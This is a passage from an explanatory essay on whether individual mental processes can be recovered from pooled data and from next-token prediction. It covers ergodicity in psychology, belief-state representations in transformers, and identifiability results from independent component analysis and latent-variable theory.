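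Averaging can also make it look as if there is an extra process. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, three groups of trainees practised a keyhole-surgery knot 69 times in a row. A single exponential best fitted most individual curves, but a sum of two, one fast and one slow, best fitted all three group curves. Someone who saw only the group curves might infer that each trainee learned through both a fast process and a slow one. The average in the table above is also exactly the sum of a fast exponential and a slow one, which come from different people.

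### When other people can stand in for one person

Learning curves are one instance of a wider problem. Psychologists often measure many people once and draw conclusions about what happens inside each of them. Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that this is legitimate only if the process is ergodic, a term he took from physics. For an ergodic process, one person measured many times gives the same statistics as many people measured once. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, set out two conditions:

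- Stationarity: the statistical properties of each person's record, such as its mean and variance, stay the same over time.
- Homogeneity: those properties are the same for every person.

Learning, development and ageing break the first condition by definition, and ordinary individual differences break the second. Hamaker and Schuurman describe a case based on a study of schoolchildren by Bernhard Schmitz and Ellen Skinner. Some children worked harder after they felt in control of a task, while others relaxed. If the two groups were equally large and their reactions equally strong, the pooled data would show no effect of feeling in control on effort, even though it changed how hard every child worked.

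The second condition can fail even when everyone works in the same way, if their averages differ. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus borrow a typing example from Hamaker in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018). Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have more experience, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

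A single measurement of each typist mixes the two relationships. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows how the result depends on both. In the simplest case, lasting differences between people account for the same share s of the variance in speed and in mistakes, and the correlation across people measured once is

r = s × r(between people) + (1 − s) × r(within a person).

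Suppose the correlation between typists' averages is −0.8 and the correlation within each typist is +0.6. If s, the share of variance that lies between typists, is 80 per cent, the correlation across all the single measurements is −0.52. It is −0.10 if s is 50 per cent and +0.32 if s is 20 per cent. The sign therefore depends on how much the recruited typists differ from one another, even though every typist works in the same way in all three cases.

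Fisher and colleagues examined how far real data depart from ergodicity by reanalysing six data sets in which people had given repeated reports of their moods or had their heart activity recorded. In one, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers treated everyone's first report as one cross-section, everyone's second as another, and so on, and compared these cross-sections with the records of single individuals. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times as large within individuals as in the cross-sections. *Person, Population, Mechanism* cites one of the starker results. Fear and avoidance always rose together across people, but some individuals' own records showed no such link, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

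Most of these samples came from studies of people with psychiatric disorders, and moods may vary more from person to person than, say, the way people read a word. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, studied a more basic ability in a much larger sample. Over 360 trials in a brain scanner, 4,423 young people pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but tried to hold back on the 60 trials that included a stop signal. The researchers asked whether people who were slower on average had more activity in a given brain area, and whether that area was more active on a person's own slower trials. The two relationships differed widely, and in some networks they had opposite signs. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison between people used the difference in activity between stopping and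 responding, while the comparison within people followed the signal from trial to trial.

Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, conclude that we can learn nothing about the individual from analyses of differences between people, except in the rare cases where the process meets the conditions. That is too strong if it means group data can never count against a theory of individuals. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* argues that a theory stated formally enough will often predict patterns both within people and between them. Researchers can then test it against both, much as Estes proposed for learning curves.

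### Predicting from a person's own record

The averaging argument has less force against a learner that never averages. A program that sees each person's answers in order can estimate the probability of the next answer given the earlier ones. For the ten jumpers, it would learn that anyone who has been right once will be right from then on, and that someone who has been wrong five times has a one in five chance of being right on trial 6, because five learners have not yet jumped and one of them jumps on that trial. The group curve gives everybody a 60 per cent chance on that trial.

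Ordered records also distinguish jumpers from gradual learners. A gradual learner has about a 19 per cent chance of producing a record with one clean jump by luck. The chance that ten gradual learners would all do so is about one in 20 million.

The form of the prediction also matters. The two people in the practice table start at 500 and 900 milliseconds. Given only those times, a program that forecasts a single number for block 1 would minimize squared error, the usual measure, by predicting 700, a time that neither person produces. A program that forecasts a distribution can put half the probability on 500 and half on 900. After block 1, it can identify the learner and predict the remaining times. Language models also forecast distributions, so after an opening paragraph full of technical terms, they can assign a higher probability to an expert's next sentence than to a beginner's.

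In symbols, if z stands for the kind of person who produced the record, the best prediction is

p(next | record) = Σ p(z | record) × p(next | z, record),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of person. The record does two jobs here, helping to reveal the kind of person and showing what that person has done so far. With a short record, the prediction remains a blend. As the record grows, the blend may narrow to a single kind, if the kinds behave differently enough. Mathematicians have proved that some mixtures can be taken apart in this way and others cannot.

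Researchers can study people separately and still look for general laws. Molenaar, in *On the necessity to use person-specific data analysis approaches in psychology*, recommends analysing each person's series separately and then looking for a common model behind the results. Group statistics can also help a learner draw conclusions about individuals if it has enough other information about each one. In *Learning About Individuals from Group Statistics*, de Freitas and Kück (2005) gave a program a description of every item in several groups, but only the rough fraction of each group that had some property. The program learned to estimate which items had the property. This method depends on having the descriptions, and on their being related to the property in the same way across groups.

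The reply works only if the data show which answers came from the same person, and in what order. Suppose many jumpers are each equally likely to jump on any of the ten trials, and each leaves only one anonymous answer. On trial 6, 60 per cent of the answers will be right, just as for gradual learners. The same holds on every other trial, so a researcher could not tell the two populations apart, however many people contributed. Two linked answers per person would be enough, because a fifth of gradual learners would be right on trial 5 and wrong on trial 6, and no jumper would be.

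Two answers from each person are not always enough, because short records can't reveal patterns that appear only in longer ones. Suppose people give three answers, each A or B. Some toss a coin every time. Others toss a coin for the first two, then answer A if those two matched and B if they didn't. Any two answers from the second group look like independent coin tosses, so a collection with only two answers from each person could never reveal the rule, however many people it included.

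Written text falls somewhere between these extremes. A predictor can learn a good deal about the writer of a long essay from its thousands of linked words. But much online text is short, often anonymous or pseudonymous, and nothing may connect a comment to others that the same person wrote years earlier. Several people may have edited a document, and its sentences may not be in the order in which anyone thought of them. A predictor can learn little about an individual from such text beyond what a single document shows.

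Slow changes within a person are the hardest to see in pooled data. If someone becomes more cautious between the ages of 20 and 50, and nothing links their early writing to their late writing, they appear in the data as two people, a bold young writer and a cautious older one. A learner could still compare writers of different ages, but to infer how a person changes, it would have to assume that the 50-year-olds once wrote as the 20-year-olds do now.

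## The case that predicting text well requires modelling its causes

Some AI researchers think that a learner cannot predict people very well without learning what goes on in their minds. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of this view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might let a model match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said that people behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

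In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, credited Sutskever with the idea that text is a shadow cast by causal processes, and that learning to predict the text therefore means learning to predict those processes.

Training scores a model on each token by its loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 10 bits when p is 1/1,024. The model can therefore lower its average loss by using any clue in the earlier text that bears on the next token.

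Suppose a document contains a pupil's subtraction homework. The pupil never borrows and takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he or she writes 25 for 52 − 37 instead of 15. A model whose predictions are based only on how often pupils write each answer might give 25 a probability of 5 per cent, which is a log loss of 4.3 bits. The loss would fall to 0.07 bits if the model inferred this pupil's habit from the earlier sums and gave 25 a probability of 95 per cent. There are about 400,000 ways to subtract one three-digit number from a larger one, so memorising what pupils write for each would work much less well than finding the rule.

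The full argument needs three premises: that the loss keeps falling as models improve, that beyond some point a model can lower it further only by tracking what caused the text, and that training finds solutions of this kind. The homework example partly supports the second premise. To predict the pupil's answers, a model has to track the pupil's habit, because the habit changes the answers. It doesn't have to track whether the pupil has forgotten how to borrow or thinks the order of the digits doesn't matter, unless the two kinds of pupil write something different elsewhere.

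### Text that follows a hash

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how demanding prediction can be. A hash function turns a piece of text into a random-looking string of characters, called a hash. Computing the hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. The internet may contain a list in which each line gives a hash followed by the text that produced it. To predict the text from the hash, a model would have to reverse the function.

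Suppose a writer picks four words at random from a list of 2,000, runs the hash function on them once, and types the hash before the words. A model reading from left to right has to predict the words from the hash. Trial and error would take about 8 trillion attempts on average, out of 16 trillion possible phrases, or three months at a million attempts per second. A model that can't do this can only spread its probability evenly over the 2,000 words at each position, for a loss of about 44 bits per phrase.

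Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. This is a good answer to the view that a model trained on human text must stop improving at the human level.

This example gives less support to the claim that prediction recovers the writer's process. A model could know exactly how the writer made the list and still fail to predict it, because it might be unable to run the function backwards. A model that succeeded would be inverting the function, which the writer never did. If no model can succeed, the loss on such lists stops falling.

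### Models as simulators

In *Simulators* (2022), an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture, the pseudonymous writer janus instead compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks without being either. Janus argued that the model is a rule for how text continues, and that this rule produces the characters in its output (the "simulacra"). The same model can write lines for both a schemer and the person who foils the scheme, and it need not share a character's goals or foolishness to predict what that character will say.

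janus also spelled out where the first premise leads. If the loss on new text kept going down, the model would have to learn every pattern that language contains, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. The essay put aside whether existing methods could get that far.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that a model's prediction covers all the sources that might have produced the text so far, whereas the word "simulator" can suggest that the model runs one particular imaginary person. Given the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub, one OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the story coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. It presumably spread that probability across many of the newspaper's writers. A predictor with only a short record of a person similarly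 blends the kinds of person who might have produced it.

The essay's other objection is that a model can predict human text well and still simulate it badly. For example, a language model could be given an extra token that never occurs in human text. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1 per cent at every step until it appears, then repeats it forever. This change raises the model's loss on human text by only about 0.014 bits per token. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens of its own, the extra token has a 99.996 per cent chance of appearing. Only a perfect predictor would be certain to avoid this kind of failure.

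### What the success of large models shows

By late 2026, models that were first trained to predict human text were finishing long professional tasks and proving new theorems. It is hard to see how a system could do this with only a record of which words tend to follow which. Their success is therefore good evidence that they have learned a great deal about what the text describes.

But after learning to predict text, these models were also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

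Reinforcement learning could hardly have worked alone, though. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so it would have no successes to learn from. Text prediction supplies a model whose attempts are sometimes right. The finished model's score does not show how much each stage contributed. Giving the base model many attempts at the same problems would be more informative, because if it sometimes solves a problem, text prediction alone was enough to make that possible.

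Even if a model succeeded by learning from text alone, its success would be weak evidence that it works as people do. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however the prover found it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists several ways in which a model that only imitates people can outperform them. The simplest is averaging. If 100 people estimate a length with independent errors of about 10 centimetres each, their average is off by about 1 centimetre. A model that learns to give the average answer will beat nearly all of them without following any one person's method. A model can also answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, or fill the gap between what two people know.

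In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever himself said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If a model had acquired human ways of thinking, one would expect it to apply lessons to new situations roughly as people do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he suspected the cause was reinforcement learning or poorly chosen data. If he was right, the weakness is not evidence against text prediction itself. He was also talking about the models of 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

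### Tracking a hidden state

Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, makes the second premise exact for a class of simple sources called hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to a new state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

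A hypothetical clerk is either fresh or tired, and gets 10 per cent of entries wrong when fresh and 50 per cent wrong when tired. After each entry, the clerk has a 20 per cent chance of switching to the other condition. An observer sees only whether each entry is right or wrong, and initially thinks the clerk is equally likely to be fresh or tired.

The first entry is wrong. The chance of a tired clerk and an error was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of a fresh clerk and an error was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given the error, the probability that the clerk was tired is 0.25/0.30, or 83 per cent. The clerk's condition may have changed since then, so the chance of tiredness at the next entry is 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2, or 70 per cent. The chance that the next entry is wrong is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 per cent.

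| Entries so far | Chance the clerk is now tired | Chance the next entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong | 70% | 38% |
| Right | 41% | 27% |
| Wrong, wrong | 75% | 40% |
| Wrong, right | 54% | 32% |
| Right, wrong | 67% | 37% |
| Right, right | 37% | 25% |

In general, if η lists the probabilities of the hidden states and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, the new list is

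η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

This list is called the belief state, and it contains everything in the past record that helps to predict the future. A perfect predictor needs it, as the clerk's record shows. Each belief gives a different chance of error, so a predictor that confused two beliefs would get at least one of those chances wrong.

Two beliefs about a source can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Consider a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two matched and 1 if they didn't. For a predictor that knows where each group of three starts, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. So even a learner scored only on its next-token predictions can benefit from keeping information about tokens further ahead.

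### Belief states inside transformers

None of this guarantees that a real network tracks beliefs in a recognisable form. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer takes in a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to those numbers before passing the list on.

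One network learned to predict the symbols emitted by a source with three hidden states, and it saw only those symbols. An observer's beliefs about the source's current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. The correct beliefs for all possible records of symbols form a fractal. Researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on records left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the records, the outputs collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

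They ran a second test on a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on them. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched those between next-token predictions far less well (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to predicting the next token.

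These sources had only three to five hidden states, and reading a belief off a network does not show that the network uses it. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six pretrained language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of which had probably not been in the models' training data. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. When the researchers replaced the belief inside a model with a different one, the model's prediction generally changed to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce that prediction.

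The researchers had picked processes that the models predicted nearly optimally, so the result may not hold for other processes. They also could not rule out that the models represent some other quantity from which the beliefs can be calculated. The models' final predictions were less impressive than their internal states. One of the larger models was typically about as accurate as a predictor that looks at only the last three to five letters.

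For ordinary language, where nobody knows the true hidden states, the evidence is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes inside a pretrained language model. Only one candidate passed both a test of whether it helped predict the text and a test of whether changing it had the expected effect.

### Predicting a source without running its mechanism

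The clerk is always either fresh or tired. The 70 per cent is the observer's probability that the clerk is tired, and calculating it takes arithmetic that the clerk doesn't do. The difference between what the observer computes and what the clerk does can be much larger than this.

A hypothetical typist has two moods. In the first, the typist always types 1, then tosses a coin to decide whether to switch to the second. In the second, the typist tosses a coin to decide whether to type 1 and stay in that mood or type 0 and return to the first. A 0 therefore always shows that the typist has just returned to the first mood. After n 1s in a row since the last 0, the chance that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)), which is 25 per cent after one 1, 33 per cent after two and 37.5 per cent after three. The chance approaches 50 per cent but never reaches it. The best predictor therefore has to count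 the 1s, with no upper limit, even though the typist doesn't count them. The hardest test case in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) is a source of this kind, whose smallest ideal predictor has infinitely many states.

Predicting a sequence can also take more memory than generating it when both tasks are simple. Take a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol differs from the last 45 per cent of the time. A predictor has to remember the last symbol, which takes one bit. A generator can toss a fair coin nine times out of ten and repeat the last symbol the rest of the time. It needs to remember the last symbol only when it is going to repeat it, so its memory averages about 0.57 bits. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, found generators that need even less. They also note that infinitely many models can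 generate any given process.

Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs about the smallest source that would produce the same data, so the beliefs they found may not be about the states of the actual source. A network trained on Moore's four-state lamp would not need to represent more than two states.

A network may even have an inductive bias towards modelling causes as separate parts, which helps only when the causes really are separate. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five hidden processes whose outputs they had merged into single tokens. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, though they had room for more. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, the networks still began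 by tracking them separately, even though this made their predictions worse.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did the same for two agents that respond to each other. The network stored its beliefs about each agent separately, and the researchers could change one set without changing the other. But they also proved that any pair of interacting records can be described as the output of two such agents, so finding two agents in the network would not, on its own, show that two agents had produced the data.

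A network can also compute its beliefs differently from the textbook method. An observer of the clerk starts from the previous belief and updates it after each entry, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism looks at all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention adds up a separate correction for each token, with older tokens counting for less. For the clerk, an error on the latest entry would add 20 percentage points to the chance of tiredness, and an error on the one before would add 12. Two errors in a row would then give 82 per cent, where the correct figure is 75. In the networks studied, a later layer turned such sums into something close to the correct beliefs, so the data still determined the answer even though the network's design shaped the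 algorithm.

### Predicting an error and making one

Yudkowsky similarly argued that, since prediction is a different and harder task than being a person, it would be surprising "if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do". In his example, an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make can play them perfectly without being prone to those mistakes herself. In the homework example, a predictor can work out that 52 − 37 is 15 and still expect the pupil to write 25. People may also spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

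Both halves of his position can be true. Someone can predict how a flint will chip, another of his examples, without doing anything like what a flint does. But this limits what the prediction argument can show, because a model of a cause need not work the same way as the cause.

Replies under Yudkowsky's post questioned whether a harder task implies a different way of thinking. One commenter pointed out that brains also learn partly by predicting, and that perfectly predicting the signals from a human retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. On this view, any difference between models and people comes from their data, design and limits, not from how hard the task is in principle. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitating human text can't produce abilities beyond those of its writers. A later reviewer added that a conclusion about different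 thinking depends on whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. That seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because different tasks can still require many of the same concepts.

Another commenter thought that a predictor could work without simulating its subject, but that the more its predictions had to reveal about the subject, the more it would have to resemble a simulation. Someone else said the question was empirical, since networks might mostly learn the same obvious things that brains do. The belief-state experiments suggest that a network could represent the same things as a brain but compute them differently.

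Much then depends on where a model gets its most useful abilities. Hashes are a tiny part of the internet, and one commenter doubted that training would get far with such hard cases when there was a "sea of easier sequences" to learn from. If most of the improvement comes from ordinary explanations, arguments and stories, those abilities may come from concepts that the writers themselves used. But working out who is speaking from a few clues also lowers the loss on ordinary text, and the writer never has to do this.

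Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had left out post-training. A base model that has seen the pupil's earlier sums should continue the homework with 25, but training that rewards correct arithmetic pushes a model towards writing 15.

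## The case that hidden causes can be recovered under stated conditions

Anderson could always build a rival theory because he put almost no limits on the processes it might use. Statisticians who study latent variables start by assuming limits, for instance that two hidden causes are independent or that their effects add up. They then work out which hidden quantities can be recovered from the data, and which changes to those quantities would leave the data unchanged. Some of their proofs require only ordinary outputs, not interventions or observations of the system's inner workings.

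### Two voices and two microphones

Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write the recordings as

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the voices and the four a's depend on how far each speaker is from each microphone. Anyone who knew the a's could solve for the voices with school algebra, but a listener has only x₁ and x₂. Psychologists face the same problem when each test score blends several abilities.

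The recordings can't determine the scale, sign or order of the voices. For example, doubling s₁ while halving a₁₁ and a₂₁ leaves both recordings unchanged, and so does swapping the labels of the two voices. These ambiguities don't matter to someone who wants to hear what each person said.

Rotation is a more serious problem. Scale both sources to have mean 0 and variance 1, and define

r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and r₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

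Then s₁ = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and s₂ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2, and substituting these into the first equation gives

x₁ = [(a₁₁ + a₁₂)/√2] r₁ + [(a₁₂ − a₁₁)/√2] r₂.

The same works for x₂, so the recordings are also a mixture of r₁ and r₂, with different coefficients. Like the voices, r₁ and r₂ are uncorrelated. A listener can reject r₁ and r₂ as the original voices only by noticing that they aren't independent.

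If both sources are Gaussian (their values follow a bell curve), the rotation cannot be detected. Their joint density is (1/2π)e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so r₁ and r₂ have the same joint density and are also independent. This is true for every angle of rotation, so no amount of data would be enough to determine which angle is correct.

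Now suppose each source is a coin toss, +1 or −1. Then r₂ is 0 whenever r₁ is √2 or −√2, and it is √2 or −√2 whenever r₁ is 0. The value of one restricts the value of the other, so r₁ and r₂ can't be the independent sources.

Independent component analysis uses this difference. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than its parts are, so the method looks for the combination of recordings that is least Gaussian. One measure is kurtosis, which for a quantity y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a coin toss. For the combination y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ of two coin tosses, it is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −2 at 0 and 90 degrees, −1.25 at 30 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees. It is furthest from zero when y is one of the original sources. If s₂ is Gaussian, the kurtosis is −2cos⁴θ, which is furthest from zero when y is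 s₁, and s₂ is then the combination uncorrelated with s₁. The method can therefore still recover both sources when one is Gaussian, but not when both are.

*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives the standard conditions for recovering hidden sources from recordings of their mixtures: the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, there are as many recordings as sources, and the mixing could be reversed if it were known. Unlimited data then determine the sources except for their scale, sign and order.

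The same idea can sometimes show which of two observed quantities causes the other. Let x₁ be a coin toss scored as 1 or −1, and let x₂ = x₁ + e, where e is a second toss scored the same way. Subtracting x₁ from x₂ leaves e, which is independent of x₁. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2. Its error depends on x₂, since it is 0 when x₂ is 2 or −2 but never 0 when x₂ is 0. A true cause would leave an independent error, so x₂ is not the cause. With Gaussian data, both directions would fit equally well. The inference assumes that one quantity causes the other and that the relationship is linear. A hidden common cause could make the conclusion wrong.

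An algorithm for independent component analysis returns components whether or not the conditions hold. Many versions force their estimates to be uncorrelated, so they can't return two abilities that are correlated across people, however many test scores they have. Hyvärinen reports that the method often works quite well even when the sources are far from independent, though the theorem no longer guarantees it. He also complains that researchers often publish components without validation, and he recommends checking whether the same ones appear in separate data sets. That would expose chance results, but a false assumption can produce the same wrong component in every data set.

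### When the mixing is not a weighted sum

There is little reason to think that a writer's beliefs and aims combine in a sentence as voices combine in a microphone. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can be any reversible function, independence is no longer enough to recover the hidden causes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result for programs that try to represent each hidden factor separately. Any two or more independent hidden factors with a smooth distribution can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the distribution unchanged.

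Rotation can scramble variables even when they aren't Gaussian. Suppose patience and boldness are independent, and we measure each as a percentile. We then convert both percentiles to positions on a bell curve, rotate by 45 degrees and convert back. Someone at the 84th percentile for patience and the 50th for boldness moves to the 76th on one new trait and the 24th on the other. Across the population, the new traits are also independent, and people are spread evenly over the percentiles of each. As in Anderson's argument, a rival process that starts from the new traits could therefore fit the whole population's behaviour perfectly.

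Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to pick out the good networks without consulting the true factors.

They left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. Real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. But the bias has to match the process that produced the data, and we can't tell from the data whether it does.

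### Letting the context vary

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, found a way round the problem that uses one more observed variable, u. It could be the time, a label or the previous observation. Their model is

p(x, z | u) = p(x | z) p(z | u),

where z is the list of latent variables and x is the output. The context u changes how likely different values of z are, but not how z produces x.

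A mixed version of the hidden causes now has to fit the data in every context. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians that both have variance 1 in the morning, and the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the evening. The 45-degree rotation still can't be detected from the morning data. In the evening, the rotated variables have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2, or −1.5, so they aren't independent. Of the two pairs, only the original is independent at both times.

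If evenings changed only the averages of z₁ and z₂, however, the ambiguity would remain, because the rotated variables would be independent at both times.

Khemakhem and colleagues can recover latent variables even from a complicated nonlinear mixture if the variables change enough from one context to another. Their method cannot determine the order of the variables or the scale on which each is measured, such as decibels or units of pressure for loudness. On artificial data with known latent variables, it came close to the true joint distribution of those variables and the outputs, whereas a similar network that ignored the context did not.

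Many features of written text could serve as u, such as the date, the website or the topic, but the assumptions about people are harder to meet. The latent variables z must be independent within each context, yet what people believe and what they want are often linked even on a single website. The step from z to the text x must also be the same in every context. If people state their opinions plainly on one forum and sarcastically on another, a method that assumes a fixed step may show a change of opinion where only the style changed.

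Finally, different values of z must produce different outputs, apart from noise. Moore's four-state lamp doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a thought that leaves no trace in what someone writes. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of behaviourally identical states.

### Kinds of people and changing conditions

Latent variables can also be categories, such as the kinds of learner in a pooled data set. Suppose a school has two kinds of pupil, and each pupil answers a few equally hard questions. Within each kind, a pupil's answers are independent of one another.

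| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Half get 90% right, half get 30% right | 80% get 75% right, 20% get none right |
| Chance that one answer is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two answers are both right | 45% | 45% |
| Chance that three answers are all right | 38% | 34% |

With two answers from each pupil, nobody could tell the schools apart. Three answers separate them, and in fact three are enough to recover almost any mixture of two kinds, including the size of each group. Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes gave general conditions in 2009, building on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. For r kinds of people and three questions with k₁, k₂ and k₃ possible answers, almost every mixture is identifiable, up to the names of the kinds, if

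min(r, k₁) + min(r, k₂) + min(r, k₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

With two kinds and three right-or-wrong questions, both sides equal 6, so the condition is met. With three kinds, the left side is still 6 but the right side is 8, so three questions are not enough. Five are enough, because pairing four of them gives two questions with four possible answers each, and the left side becomes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

The theorem does not give the number of kinds, so it has to come from elsewhere. Imagine a third school with no kinds at all, where pupils' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The chances that a pupil gets every question right on a test of one, two or three questions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A mixture of two equal groups, who get 21 and 79 per cent of answers right, gives the same chances. A researcher who assumed two kinds would therefore find two kinds, and the model would fit perfectly however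 many pupils were tested. A fourth question would reveal the mistake, but only by a small difference, since 20 per cent of pupils would get all four right and the two-kind model predicts 19.4 per cent.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes extended the result to hidden Markov processes, such as the clerk who is either fresh or tired. Suppose a process has r hidden states and κ possible outputs. The probabilities of all runs of 2k + 1 outputs determine almost every such process if the number of ways to choose κ − 1 things from k + κ − 1 is at least r. For the clerk, k = 1 is enough, so the probabilities of runs of three entries alone determine both error rates and both chances of switching.

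"Almost every" allows exceptions. If the clerk has a 50 per cent chance of switching after each entry, every entry has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, regardless of the earlier ones. A clerk with no hidden conditions and a steady 30 per cent error rate would leave the same record. The four-state lamp is another exception. If a real clerk tires gradually through the day, a two-state analysis will still yield two conditions and the rates of switching between them.

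### What next-token prediction determines

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, applied this style of argument to language models. They suppose that a combination of concepts, c, lies behind both the earlier text x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over all combinations. The concepts are discrete, such as topic, language or tone, and they can influence one another. Once c is fixed, the earlier text has no further bearing on the next token.

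A language model's final layer turns the earlier text into a list of numbers, f(x), and the model also stores a list g(y) for each token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get f(x)·g(y), and p(y | x) is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). The theorem concerns a model whose predictions are exactly right. Under further conditions,

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the text, and A and b are the same for all texts. In other words, the network's last layer would hold a linear summary of what a perfect reader could infer about the concepts.

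The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any c,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over c, weighting each combination by p(c | y), and subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The left side is then (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x), and the right side consists of a weighted sum of the log-probabilities in log p(c | x), a constant and a remainder from the last term. If the tokens' lists are varied enough to supply as many separate equations as f(x) has entries, one can solve for f(x).

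To make the remainder small, they assume that the text and next token together leave almost no doubt about c. They also assume that swapping one token used in the equations for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. This second assumption is a problem because, if none of those tokens gives much information about c, the odds between them hardly vary from one text to another, and the proof uses those odds to determine f(x). The permitted error can then be as large as the variation the theorem is supposed to explain.

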